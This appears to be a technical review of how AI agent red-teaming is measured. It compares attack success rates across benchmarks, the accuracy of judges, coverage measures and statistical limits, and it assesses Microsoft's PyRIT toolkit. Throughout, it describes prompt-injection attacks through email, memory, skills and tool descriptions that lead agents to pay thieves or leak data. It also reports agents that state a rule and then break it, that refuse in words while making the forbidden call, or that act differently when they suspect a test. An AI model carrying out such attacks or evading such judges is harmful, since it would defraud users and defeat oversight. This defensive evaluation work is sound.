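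For the payment assistant, a tester giving a complete result might report that an attacker targeted 100 bill-paying tasks, could send up to ten emails for each, saw only whether the money arrived, stopped each task at the first payment, and succeeded on 40 tasks. The tester would also report how many trials the attacker had used beforehand to develop the emails.

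## Whether reported attack success rates can be trusted

DTap and OpenART both tested OpenClaw running on GPT-5.5 while its user made only honest requests. Attacks succeeded 17.7% of the time in DTap and 85.6% of the time in OpenART. Chance can't explain the gap, because DTap's rate comes from 1,998 tasks and random variation would move it by only about two percentage points either way.

### Why OpenClaw has two such different rates

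The most important difference is probably how the attackers prepared. Chen, Liu and colleagues developed DTap's attacks against GPT-5.1 on another harness and replayed them on OpenClaw, with one attempt each. Chen, Wang and colleagues ran OpenART's attacker on OpenClaw itself, where it revised its changes after each round and kept its best result. These two advantages can produce a gap this large, as in the BrowseSafe++ experiments, where repeated rewriting raised the success rate against GPT-5.5 from at most 4% to 65%.

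OpenART's tasks are also much longer. The longest chain of dependent tool calls in a typical task has 32 steps, compared with 2 in DTap, so the agent has many more chances to read something harmful or copy something private.

OpenART's attacker also had broader access than DTap's. It could change seven kinds of content on OpenClaw, including standing instructions and long-term memory, which an outsider who can only send email can't edit. DTap limits the attacker to the entry points listed for each task.

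The success rate also depends on the attackers' goals. In DTap, the rate against this same agent ranged from 0% on macOS tasks to 42.4% on office workflows, so a different mix of tasks would have given a different average. OpenART, by contrast, tests only for leaks of private material.

OpenART's success rule works in the other direction, because requiring a second judge to confirm each success can only lower the rate.

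The published results don't show how much each difference contributes. A tester could find out by running DTap's attack generator directly against OpenClaw, or by counting only the first round in OpenART.

Comparing attack success rates within one benchmark is safer than comparing them across benchmarks. Both DTap and OpenART found that OpenClaw was easier to attack with DeepSeek-V4-Pro than with GPT-5.5. But the difference was 24 points in DTap and less than 3 in OpenART, where nearly every attack succeeded against both models, so a large difference wasn't possible.

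### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, for example, would fail the first condition even if both were measured carefully.

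The two attack success rates reported for OpenClaw fail the first condition, though both could be accurate. DTap's 17.7% is an estimate of how often attacks made for another agent work on OpenClaw at the first attempt. OpenART's 85.6% is an estimate of how often an attacker with broad access and several rounds can cause a leak.

Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in research on chatbots. One paper reported that its jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older method. But the new method sampled 392 responses for each harmful request, while the older one sampled only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

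Papers also calculate success rates differently. Zhou and colleagues' main success rate for SIRAJ covers only tests that the agent at first refused. If an agent fails 40 of 100 tests immediately and the attacker then succeeds on 30 of the other 60, the success rate is 50% by this measure and 70% over all the tests. In SIR, Xiong and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent also completes the user's task. Against one of their three targets, this rate was 54%, while the attacker's goal was reached in 60% of cases.

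Readers often can't correct for such differences. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their released code. They had to run new experiments because the saved data were not detailed enough to reanalyze. A replayable record should therefore contain the result of every attempt, along with its task, threat model and settings, so that another tester can recalculate the rate under a different definition.

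### What counts as a success

The survey *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) distinguishes three levels of attack success. In model compromise, hostile content changes the model's response. In agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action. System impact requires a verifiable change, such as a payment the owner didn't authorize.

Existing benchmarks use "attack success rate" for all three. In *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026), an attack on a web page succeeds if the model predicts a click inside the area of a malicious button. The benchmark doesn't check whether the click happens or what it does. ASB, an older agent benchmark, counts a harmful tool call as a success even if the agent also refuses. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found a refusal in 5% to 28% of the attacks ASB counted as successes, so it adds a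 stricter rate that excludes those cases.

For the payment assistant, the stricter rate would understate the harm, because a refusal doesn't return money already sent, while the looser rate would overstate it if the bank had rejected the payment. A tool should record the attempted call, its result and the final balance, and report attempts separately from completed harm.

### How accurate the judges are

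The simplest judge searches the agent's text for set phrases. This can work for a narrow question, such as whether the agent refused. In the ASB experiments, using a language model instead of a keyword search to detect refusals changed the measured effects by at most 1.2 points. But a keyword search of the agent's reply cannot establish whether a payment went through.

A language model judge that reads only the reply has the same problem, and its scores can hide it. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in agents' runs and kept a clean version of each run. Some kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the scenario, but it flagged the clean versions just as often, so it could not tell the two apart. A tool's developer should test a judge on matched pairs like these before relying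 on it.

Judges that read the whole transcript do better but still miss many unsafe runs. OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark for computer-use agents, has 150 runs that people labeled as safe or unsafe. Its GPT-4.1 judge matched the human labels on 84% of the runs, and 95% of its unsafe labels were correct. But it caught only 64% of the unsafe runs, so its labels would give an unsafe rate of 27%, compared with 41% from the human labels.

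Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World*, tested whether a judge does better by inspecting the environment. One version of their judge read the transcript. The other never saw the transcript but could query the files, browser data and other state the agent left behind. The table shows the share of confirmed harms each version caught, on runs where both reached a verdict.

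| Test environment | Harms | Transcript judge | State judge | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap file system | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% |
| DTap browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% |

Across all 127 harms, the state judge alone caught 33, the transcript judge alone caught 10, and both missed 18. This strongly supports the outcome check, but a tool should also use the transcript. However, accepting a warning from either judge raised false alarms on OS-Harm's 86 harmless runs from 6 to 15. The state judge also reached no verdict on 26 of 75 browser runs.

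A single judge given both kinds of evidence caught fewer harms than the two separate judges in every environment, although the margins were small. Once it had an account of what happened, the combined judge did less checking, and on OS-Harm it made about half as many tool calls as the state judge. Setia and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the two verdicts separate and treating a disagreement as a reason to investigate.

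The transcript is also partly the agent's own account. In a small experiment, Setia and colleagues kept the harmful command the same but added text to the task saying the action was authorized. With the added text, the transcript judge caught one of six harms, down from four. The state judge caught all six both times. The sample is too small to rule out chance.

*REDAgentBench* (Zixing Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on a larger scale, with 1,661 test cases involving email, banking, files and other services, run across six models and three harnesses. Judging from the transcript gave harm rates 7.7 to 11.7 percentage points lower than checking the environment. About 66% of the attacks succeeded on average, so judging from the transcript would miss roughly 12% to 18% of the successes. In 17.9% of the confirmed harmful cases, the agent stated the relevant rule before breaking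 it, and a judge could easily mistake such a statement for safe behavior.

### What coded checks miss

A coded check of the environment gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it detects only what its author expected. If a DTap check covers only one folder, an agent can save a stolen file in another without triggering it. In four tests where the instructions named no particular target, the original checks detected one harm and Setia and colleagues' state judge detected all four. They suggest using such a judge occasionally to find routes the coded checks miss, then writing a coded check for each.

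The state judge missed a deletion because it couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. It also missed a keylogger, a program that records keystrokes, because the effect hadn't appeared when the judge checked. A tool should save the environment's state before the test, let scheduled or delayed actions run, and then compare the final state with the saved one.

Some harms never change the environment. If a hostile email causes the payment assistant to tell its owner that a fake invoice is genuine, the ledger looks normal until the owner pays. Of the ten harms that only the transcript judge caught, eight were OS-Harm runs in which the agent followed a harmful instruction without changing the environment.

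To judge whether an answer is misleading, the tool needs a record of the correct one. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) counts an answer as tampered with only if it contradicts the task's source material and the false value can be traced to something the agent wrote. For the fake invoice, the judge would compare the assistant's answer with the list of real suppliers. Even then, the final state doesn't show whether the agent noticed the attack, warned the user or hid what it did, a limitation Xiong and colleagues acknowledge in their own checks. The tool has to look for warnings in the transcript.

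### Combining verdicts

OpenART counts an attack as successful only if its coded check and its model judge agree. This protects against false alarms, but a real success goes uncounted if either one misses it. By contrast, *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, counts a run as a violation whenever its code finds one, and a model judge examines only the remaining runs. The judge isn't told which model it is assessing, and it must cite the tool call and the limit it broke.

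Suppose two judges each catch 90% of successful attacks and make independent mistakes. Requiring both to flag an attack catches 81% of successful attacks. Accepting a flag from either catches 99%, but also lets in false alarms from both. A tester looking for flaws to fix should count attacks flagged by either judge and have a person review the disagreements. Someone publishing a ranking may prefer OpenART's rule of requiring both, but should also report the attack success rate under each judge alone.

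A human audit of OpenART's evaluators found 99.3% of the sample correct, so evaluator bugs are unlikely to explain the 85.6% attack success rate. But the evaluators search for marked phrases from the protected files, so they could miss an agent that leaked the same information in its own words. The second judge couldn't correct this, because an attack counts as successful only if the judge and the evaluator agree.

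Even an accurate judge can distort a comparison if it makes different mistakes on different agents. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected measured rate as

measured rate = T × α + F × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, T is the share of real successes the judge catches, and F is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two agents. If T is 90% and F is 30% for one agent, its measured rate is 60%. If T is 76% and F is 16% for the other, its measured rate is 46%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet one agent looks clearly safer.

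A tool should therefore have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each agent and report the errors for each agent separately. This is especially important when the judge uses the same model as one of the agents, as OpenART's GLM-5.2 judge does, because models can favor their own output. The people checking also need access to the environment. OS-Harm's human labels were based on transcripts, so they could miss some of the same harms as a judge that sees only transcripts.

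### Weak agents that look safe

In DTap, indirect attacks succeeded 28.5% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B and 40.0% of the time against GPT-5.4 in the same harness. But GPT-OSS-120B completed only 36.2% of ordinary tasks. Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that it complied with most attacks but often failed to finish them.

The results for customer relations and telecom tasks support this explanation. In customer relations, GPT-OSS-120B completed 4.2% of the ordinary tasks, and 9.3% of the attacks on it succeeded, compared with 53.8% for GPT-5.4. In telecom, GPT-OSS-120B completed 65.0% of the ordinary tasks, and its attack success rate was 53.1%, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.4. Office workflows don't fit the pattern, since GPT-OSS-120B completed 56.8% of the ordinary tasks but only 7.2% of the attacks on it succeeded.

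Aider may look safe in OpenART for the same reason. It completed 70.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with an average of 87.4%. But Nanobot, the harness with the next-lowest completion rate, had an above-average attack success rate of 88.1%. A tester therefore can't correct for a harness's weakness by dividing its attack success rate by its completion rate.

The utility measure shows when to doubt a low attack success rate. To find out why the rate is low, the tool should test whether the agent can perform the steps the attack requires. It can do this with a harmless task that has the same steps, such as paying a second genuine supplier. This works better than asking directly for the harmful result, which almost all the agents refused when Chen, Liu and colleagues tried it.

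A log of how far each attack got also helps, because a low rate of harm can mean that the agent never read the relevant pages (*SEAM*, 2026). *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, records clicks on the planted link or button separately from the final outcome.

### Results that change from run to run

If 20 of 100 attacks succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 13% to 29%. A second agent may be no worse than the first even if 27 of 100 attacks succeed against it. Testing both agents on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task helps, because neither agent can then get an easier set.

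Adding more tasks doesn't show whether the same attack would work twice. *REDAgentBench* replayed cases that had ended in harm to see whether a reminder of the relevant rule would prevent it. Its published figures imply 496 replayed cases, of which 434 ended in harm again without the reminder, so about one in eight harmful results did not recur. A tester relying on a single replay could have concluded that those flaws were fixed.

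An average success rate can hide the effect of the model's settings. Chouldechova and colleagues varied how randomly a chatbot chose its words. With one attempt per request, about 20% of the attacks succeeded at every setting except the most random ones. But as randomness increased, more requests had a small chance of success, so a larger share succeeded at least once in 49 attempts. A tool should therefore save the number of successes for each task as well as the average. It should also save the judge's version and verdicts, because a model judge's verdict on the same evidence can change from one run to the next.

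### Agents that recognize a test

An agent may be more careful if it suspects it is being tested, or less careful if it believes nothing in the environment is real. The newer models in Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident may have been less careful for the second reason. The measured rate could therefore be too low or too high, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

A tool should save any reasoning the model writes, mark the runs in which it mentions a test, and report the attack success rate for those runs separately. The model may also have suspected a test in the unmarked runs, since *SEAM* notes that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions. The tool can check for this more directly by running the same attacks in two copies of the environment, one with obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder names and a nearly empty mailbox, and one that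 resembles months of real use. A difference in the results would show that such signs affect the agent, though both copies might still contain clues that the tester hasn't noticed.

Asking the agent whether it thinks the situation is real could change the result. When *SEAM* had computer-use agents judge whether to stop just before a harmful final step, the agents took that step less often, by 5.3 percentage points without written reasoning and 11.5 points with it. A tool that questions the agent should therefore let the original run finish, then restore a copy saved at the relevant point in the run and ask the question there.

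## How coverage is judged

A coverage figure is the share of a set, such as attack surfaces or kinds of harm, that the tests have tried. It means little unless the tester states which set was used. Suppose a tester attacks the payment assistant through its mail, tool descriptions, skills and memory, each time trying to cause an unauthorized payment. The tests cover all four attack surfaces but only one kind of harm, so they would miss an email that makes the assistant leak the owner's bank statements.

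Ordinary software has accepted measures of test coverage, such as the share of a program's statements that the tests run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that agents have no widely accepted equivalent. Practitioners instead judge coverage separately for each project, for example by sampling recorded runs or testing unusual cases. The paper also notes that one run may not be typical of an agent, so any coverage figure should include the number of runs it is based on.

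### Threat lists

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of threats on a list that have at least one test. A tester who tries nine of the Cloud Security Alliance's 12 categories has covered 75% of them, whether each category had one test or a thousand. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores its attacker by how many of six threat categories the attacker activates. If activating a category requires a successful attack, a well-defended agent will lower the score even when the attacker has tried every category.

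The OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to do more than count categories: before starting, they should decide which layers of the agent to test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. The layers are the model's reasoning, the execution of tools, the infrastructure, and messages between agents. Any gap in coverage counts as a finding, so a tester with no way to attack the payment assistant's memory would report that alongside the flaws. Setting these minimums in advance keeps testers from dropping a difficult category and then claiming full coverage of the rest.

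A threat list contains only the threats its compilers thought of. Its categories can also overlap, so one poisoned supplier document might count as a test of both goal manipulation and knowledge base poisoning.

### Attack surfaces

Chen, Wang and colleagues publish a table showing which of eight attack surfaces each OpenART adapter supports. The 15 adapters give 120 adapter-surface pairs, and the table lists 84 of them (70%) as supported. The adapters for OpenCode, Hermes and OpenClaw each support seven surfaces, while nine of the others support only five.

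OpenART covers all eight surfaces, since at least two adapters support each one. But its Codex adapter can't reach short-term or long-term memory, so a company that uses Codex needs to know the coverage of that specific adapter.

A tool supports a surface if its attacker can change that surface, even if it never does. OpenART's attacker tends to repeat steps that have worked before, so it may rarely try some surfaces. A coverage report should therefore state how many attacks were delivered through each surface and how many of those the agent read.

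The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the surfaces. OpenART's "workspace" includes reports, work queues, copies of code repositories and records from services. A tester who attacked only the reports could still count the whole workspace as covered.

### Outcomes and sequences of actions

Leaking a password and leaking a social security number belong to the same risk category but are different outcomes. An agent can reach the same outcome in several ways, such as emailing the password or posting it publicly. SIRAJ, the automated attacker described earlier, is designed to vary both the outcomes and the sequences of tool calls that lead to them.

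Zhou and colleagues measured this variety on 16 agents, with four risk categories for each. They generated 30 tests for each combination of agent and category, had GPT-5 identify the sequence of tool calls in each test, and counted the distinct sequences.

| How the model wrote the tests | Different sequences per 30 tests |
|---|---|
| Each test independently | 15.6 |
| From a list of outcomes, each test independently | 18.3 |
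| From a list of outcomes, seeing the earlier tests for that outcome | 28.4 |

The last row is SIRAJ's method. Its result is 1.8 times that of the first row, which Zhou and colleagues round to two. Most of the improvement came from showing the model its earlier tests, a feature any tool could easily copy.

Adding tests also increases the number of different sequences. Agent-SafetyBench, a fixed benchmark, averaged only 5.8 different sequences per agent and category, but it had 429 tests compared with SIRAJ's 1,920. When Zhou and colleagues cut SIRAJ's set to 429 tests, its average fell to 6.6. Comparisons of variety should therefore use the same number of tests.

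Zhou and colleagues report a gain of about 2.5 times in the number of different outcomes. The baseline, 30 independently written tests, contained 6.68 on average. SIRAJ's main experiment was limited to six outcomes per category, so the gain must come from a separate experiment with longer lists. Those lists had up to 15 outcomes, so even if all 15 were different, the gain would be 2.2 times, slightly less than reported.

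The sequences are also predictions, because the model writes them before the agent runs. In successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, the agent carried out the whole predicted sequence 63.5% of the time. A tool should instead count the sequences that its logs show the agent carried out. Even then, two sequences may expose the same flaw. If the payment assistant pays a stranger after checking the calendar in one test and the contacts in another, the tester has probably found only one flaw.

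### Written policies

Chen, Liu and colleagues based DTap's risk categories on laws, service policies and risks from common uses in each of its 14 domains. The sources include Gmail's program policies and the rules of FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. The team extracted more than 300 risk categories from over 60 policies, then wrote specific attacker goals and a way to check each one. Coverage is the share of these categories with at least one test. This measure is useful to a compliance department, which can trace each test back to a rule.

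Results for each category also show patterns that an average would hide. On customer relations tasks, agents were especially vulnerable to data theft and dangerous actions. They were most resistant in categories such as fraud and impersonation, where the harm is mainly in text that a model can recognize as forbidden.

Chen, Liu and colleagues count more than 4,000 attacker goals but only 3,876 attack tasks. Unless some tasks combine several goals, some goals have no test, so a coverage report should count tests rather than goals. Because the benchmark includes only attacks that worked on GPT-5.1, a category that this model resisted well may have few tests, even if other agents are weak there.

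Policies can also miss ordinary mistakes. If two suppliers have similar names and the payment assistant guesses which one to pay, it may send the money to the wrong company without breaking any written rule.

### Task length and complexity

A test set may cover every risk but use only very short tasks. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the complexity of OpenART's tasks with that of tasks in six agent benchmarks (DTap, AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB, ToolEmu and AgentHarm). The table gives medians.

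| Benchmark | Tool calls | Longest chain of dependent calls | Stored items accessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ASB | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ToolEmu | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| AgentHarm | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| DTap | 15 | 2 | 2.5 |
| OpenART | 97 | 32 | 96.5 |

A DTap task has many more calls than an AgentDojo task, but its chains of dependent calls are just as short. For example, an agent that reads ten unrelated emails makes ten calls, none of which depends on another.

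The medians also hide a gap in task length. The middle half of OpenART's tasks use 90 to 100 calls, and the middle half of DTap's use 7 to 19, so a tester who used both would still know little about tasks that use between about 20 and 90 calls. A coverage report should give the whole range of task lengths, not just the median.

OpenART's attacker benefited more from using several surfaces on longer tasks, but this extra benefit leveled off when the added complexity came from more file formats or more calls that could run in parallel. Testers with a small budget should therefore vary the number of calls and the length of the chains first. Complexity is a poor guide to severity, though, because an agent can empty a bank account in two calls.

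### Tools, rules and code inside the agent

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes five coverage measures for agents, based on their tools, decision paths, states, boundary cases and models. Tool coverage is the share of an agent's tools that the tests call. If the payment assistant has four tools and the tests call three of them, coverage is 75%. But a test in which the assistant pays the right bill counts the same as one in which it pays a thief, because both call the payment tool.

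The instructions in skills are more specific, so a tester can check them one by one. *Skill Coverage* (2026) describes each instruction as a condition and an expected behavior. An invoice skill might require the assistant to ask the owner whenever a bill has doubled since last month. A test covers this instruction only if the run includes a doubled bill, and the evidence must come from the record of that run. Two people label a sample of cases before a language model labels the rest. This measure can't reveal an instruction that the skill's author forgot to write.

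Testers with access to the harness's code can also measure which of its decisions the tests exercise. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the points where a harness's next step depends on the model's output. Existing tests tried every outcome for 50% of the policy guards and 38% of the decisions about handling tool calls, and these were among the best-tested groups. For example, if the assistant's harness blocks unapproved payments above $500, a test with an $84 bill reaches this check but doesn't show whether it would block a larger payment. Testers can't measure this coverage for a closed product because they can't see its code.

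*RACC* (2026) measures coverage in a language model's internal representations. Older measures counted which neurons the tests activated, which becomes impractical for a large model. A tool that must work with any model backend can't rely on either kind of measure, because many providers don't give customers access to a model's internals.

### Combinations

All these measures cover one dimension at a time, but a failure may occur only with a particular combination of surface, risk, model and harness. With 8 surfaces, 10 risks, 5 models and 4 harnesses, there are 1,600 combinations. Making 25 attempts at each, as CAISI did for its attacks, would take 40,000 runs.

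Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values appear together in at least one test. Each test uses one surface and one risk, so covering all 80 pairs of a surface and a risk takes at least 80 tests. In this example, 80 tests, or 5% of the cells, are enough if the tester spreads the models and harnesses evenly across the tests.

*TestifAI* (2026) explains that this approach assumes most failures depend on only a few factors. When a failure depends on three, a pairwise set can easily miss it. Suppose false notes in long-term memory lead to unauthorized payments, but only in a harness that loads its memories at the start of every session, as Hermes does. Only one of the 80 tests combines that surface with that risk, and it uses one of the four harnesses. If the tester assigned the harnesses at random, that test has a one in four chance of using the right one. If the failure also needs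 a particular model, the chance falls to one in 20.

Covering every group of three values would take at least 400 tests. *STELLAR* (2026), a testing framework for language model applications, couldn't cover every combination of its test features, so one of its baselines covers combinations of four features at a time.

The count grows quickly if one attack can use several surfaces, as in the DTap attack that needed a skill, a tool description and an email. There are 255 ways to choose one or more of eight surfaces, which would turn the 1,600 cells into 51,000. Some cells are impossible to test. For example, OpenART can't attack Aider through skills. The report should list such cells separately so that nobody reads them as passed.

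### Finding gaps in an existing test set

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeAudit, a method meant to measure what a benchmark leaves out. A language model turns each of the benchmark's tests into a rule that would have prevented the failure. One rule might require the payment assistant to ask the owner when a search finds two suppliers with similar names. The method then keeps a small set of rules that together prevent all the failures in the benchmark.

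Another step generates 500 new tests, based on realistic sequences of tool calls and on users who mean no harm but may be vague. The researchers add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and discard each new test that becomes safe. The measure is then:

uncovered rate = new tests still unsafe under all the rules / all new tests

If 100 of 500 tests still end in harm, the uncovered rate is 20%. Across three benchmarks and 12 environments, Chen, Yan and colleagues found that more than 20% of unsafe behavior was uncovered, although individual results ranged from 5.6% to 78%. SafeAudit's tests had a higher uncovered rate than SIRAJ's in 31 of 36 comparisons.

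This is good evidence that passing a benchmark doesn't make an agent safe, but the rate depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. With the same benchmark and email environment, the rate was 9.8% for GPT-5 and 45% for Qwen3-32B. The benchmark had the same gaps in both cases, so much of the difference probably reflects how well each model followed the rules.

In a further experiment, the uncovered rate rose as Chen, Yan and colleagues added tests, then leveled off. The curve can flatten because the model writing the tests has stopped producing new kinds of tests, even if many gaps remain. Trying a different generator is an easy way to check.

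### Failures that no test has found

If 300 independent attacks on the payment assistant all fail, the true success rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 1%. For n attacks without a success, this limit is approximately 3/n.

Even with a success rate at the 1% limit, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of at least one success. The limit is much higher for small groups of tests. DTap has about 13 attack tasks per risk category, and an agent that resisted all 13 could still have a true attack success rate of up to 21%.

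Repeating the same attacks doesn't help much if the assistant always responds to them the same way. A tester who sent 30 emails ten times each would then have only 30 real trials and a limit of about 10%.

Once attacks start to succeed, the tester can estimate what share of further successes will be of a new type. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of successes so far whose type has appeared exactly once. If 200 attacks succeed and 12 of them are the only examples of their type, about 6% (12/200) of further successes should be of a type the tester hasn't seen. Types seen only once were nearly missed, so their frequency is a guide to the frequency of the types that were missed.

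The 6% is a share of successes, not attempts, so if attacks succeed 20% of the time, about 1.2% of further attempts should succeed in a new way. The estimate also doesn't show how many types remain to be found, since the 6% could come from one fairly common type or dozens of rare ones.

The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a type of attack. It will be close to zero if all attacks through email count as one type, and close to 100% if every different wording counts as a new type.

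With only 200 successes, the estimate may be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) includes a guarantee for N independent observations. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate G differs from the true share M by no more than:

|M − G| ≤ 1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

For 200 successes and 95% confidence, the margin is 36 percentage points, so the true share could be as high as 42%. Narrowing the margin to five points would take a little over 10,000 successes. The margin is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual error will often be smaller.

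Testers can also go wrong by checking the estimate repeatedly and stopping when it looks good, because it may eventually look good by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a new type of failure. The limit stays valid however often the tester checks it. The method works like a series of bets that the next session won't show a new type of failure. The odds don't favor the gambler while new failures are more common than a chosen threshold, so a large win is evidence that they have become rarer than that.

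Li, Hays and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, after sorting the failures in them into 538 types. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new type of failure in the next session was below 10%. A version that used a cheap, imperfect judge for most sessions needed only 896 carefully checked labels, but it required 8,943 sessions.

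### Why an attacker breaks these estimates

The zero-failure limit and the Good-Turing estimate both assume that future attempts will resemble past ones. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary users, whose requests next month will probably be much like this month's, but an attacker looks for requests that the tests left out.

Suppose the payment assistant pays a thief only when a false invoice arrives as a reply in an old conversation with a real supplier. If one test email in 1,000 has this form, 300 tests have a 74% chance of missing it, in which case the tester will report a limit of 1%. An attacker who discovers the weakness can use it in every email and succeed every time. The BrowseSafe++ experiments showed a similar gap between fixed and rewritten attacks.

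Li, Hays and colleagues explain why better statistics can't solve this. If the chance of failure can change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, past attempts contain no information about the next one. Their method can handle tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use, but only if the tester knows how the two differ, and nobody knows which emails a future attacker will choose.

An adaptive red-teaming tool causes the same problem during the test, because each attack depends on the results of earlier ones. If the tool keeps reusing a successful attack, few types will appear only once, and the Good-Turing estimate will be too low. A tool that deliberately seeks new types, as OpenART's does with its archive, may raise the estimate.

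Testers can still use a weaker version of the zero-failure limit if they treat each attack campaign as one trial. Suppose the tool runs 300 campaigns of up to ten emails each, chooses the tasks at random, and clears the attacker's memory before every campaign. If all 300 fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another campaign of the same kind succeeds is about 1%. An attacker that is stronger or has a larger budget might succeed far more often, so the report should state the attacker and the budget along with the limit.

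### Seeding known flaws

A tester can find out more directly what a red-teaming tool misses by planting flaws in a copy of the agent and counting how many the tool finds. Software engineers call this mutation testing. Bhardwaj adapts it to agents by changing the prompt, the tools, the model or the context the model receives.

A tester might seed flaws in the payment assistant by deleting the sentence that requires approval for large payments, making the bank's server accept any account number, or letting the assistant save text from strangers as trusted memories. The tester could also rebuild flaws from real incidents, such as the hole in the Claude chat product's web access. If the tool finds 15 of 20 seeded flaws, its detection rate is 75%, but with so few flaws, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

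The tester should also run the same attacks on the original agent, since an attack that succeeds there too may not depend on the seeded flaw. Each seeded flaw also needs a known attack, to show that it can be exploited. For example, if the harness still blocks large payments, deleting the sentence about them from the prompt may create no weakness, and the tool shouldn't lose points for finding nothing.

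How the tool recognizes a flaw also matters. Bhardwaj tested ways to detect changes that had made an agent worse. In one case, comparing detailed records of the agent's behavior had an 86% chance of detecting such changes, while comparing simple pass-or-fail results had no chance. This suggests that a seeded flaw may change what the agent does before it changes whether an attack succeeds, and that only a tool that logs every step would detect the earlier change.

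Seeded flaws can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If the tool finds 75% of the seeded flaws and six real ones, there may be about eight real flaws in total, two still hidden. This assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as seeded ones. They are probably harder to find, because people plant the flaws they can think of. Someone other than the tool's developer should therefore choose the seeded flaws and keep them secret until the test is over.

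## Which requirements existing tools meet and miss

Testers can download several tools for attacking agents, but most information about these tools comes from their developers. The most detailed outside assessment is the Cloud Security Alliance's June 2026 study of PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit.

### The study of PyRIT

PyRIT sends prompts to a target, scores the replies and logs both. In a long attack, a second model reads each reply and writes the next prompt. The alliance installed PyRIT in a container, connected it to GPT-4 and to models on Azure OpenAI, and compared its features with the alliance's guide to red-teaming agents.

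| What a tester wants to do | Support the alliance found |
|---|---|
| Send batches of prompts, hold long hostile conversations, score and log replies | Full |
| Test role escalation, false memories and changed goals | Full, but only through prompts and replies |
| Test misuse of tools | Partial: PyRIT sees what the model writes about tools, not the calls |
| Follow behavior over long tasks | Partial: nothing detects gradual change |
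| Track the agent's internal state | None |
| Test several agents working together | None |

The "Full" rating is too high for false memories. In the alliance's sample test, each prompt states that the model once received some special permission, and a scorer checks whether the model refuses to act on it. The test never writes to a memory store, so it doesn't cover the storage and retrieval that a real memory attack depends on. The sample test for tool misuse also scores only refusals, so it can miss an agent that refuses in words while making the forbidden call.

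The study also rates PyRIT at more than 95% for core red teaming, 80% for testing agents through prompts, 40% for validating whole agents, 90% for fitting into software pipelines and 30% for reporting. It doesn't explain how the alliance calculated these percentages, and they don't match its capability table. If full support counts as one point and partial support as half, the four kinds of prompt-level test score 88%, and the other three agent tests score 17%. The percentages are probably the reviewers' impressions. The ranking is believable, but the 40% isn't reliable enough to quote as a measurement.

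An appendix gives figures of 18 refusals to 20 prompts about false memories and 19 refusals to 20 prompts about tools, but these are probably examples, because it lists running the tests as a next step. Twenty prompts would also be too few to confirm the appendix's target of an exploit success rate below 5%. Even if 20 independent exploit attempts all failed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate would be about 14%.

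The sample scripts may never have run as printed. They import from `pyrit.targets`, but the module is called `pyrit.prompt_target` in Microsoft's February 2026 documentation, *pyrit.prompt_target.OpenAIResponseTarget*.

*Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a follow-up article from the Cloud Security Alliance, calls PyRIT a strong "force multiplier" for red teamers, but not a full replacement for testing the whole agent. This is the alliance's main conclusion, and it follows from how PyRIT works.

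### Which gaps remain in PyRIT

The study doesn't name the version of PyRIT it assessed. PyRIT reached version 1.0 a month later, in July 2026, according to *PyRIT*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake. By early December the current version was 1.2.1.

Microsoft's *PyRIT* release page now lists more than a dozen model providers, as well as connections through WebSockets and an automated browser. The alliance's complaint that PyRIT connects natively only to OpenAI, Azure and generic web endpoints is therefore out of date. With these connections, a tester can reach many agents through the same interface their users see.

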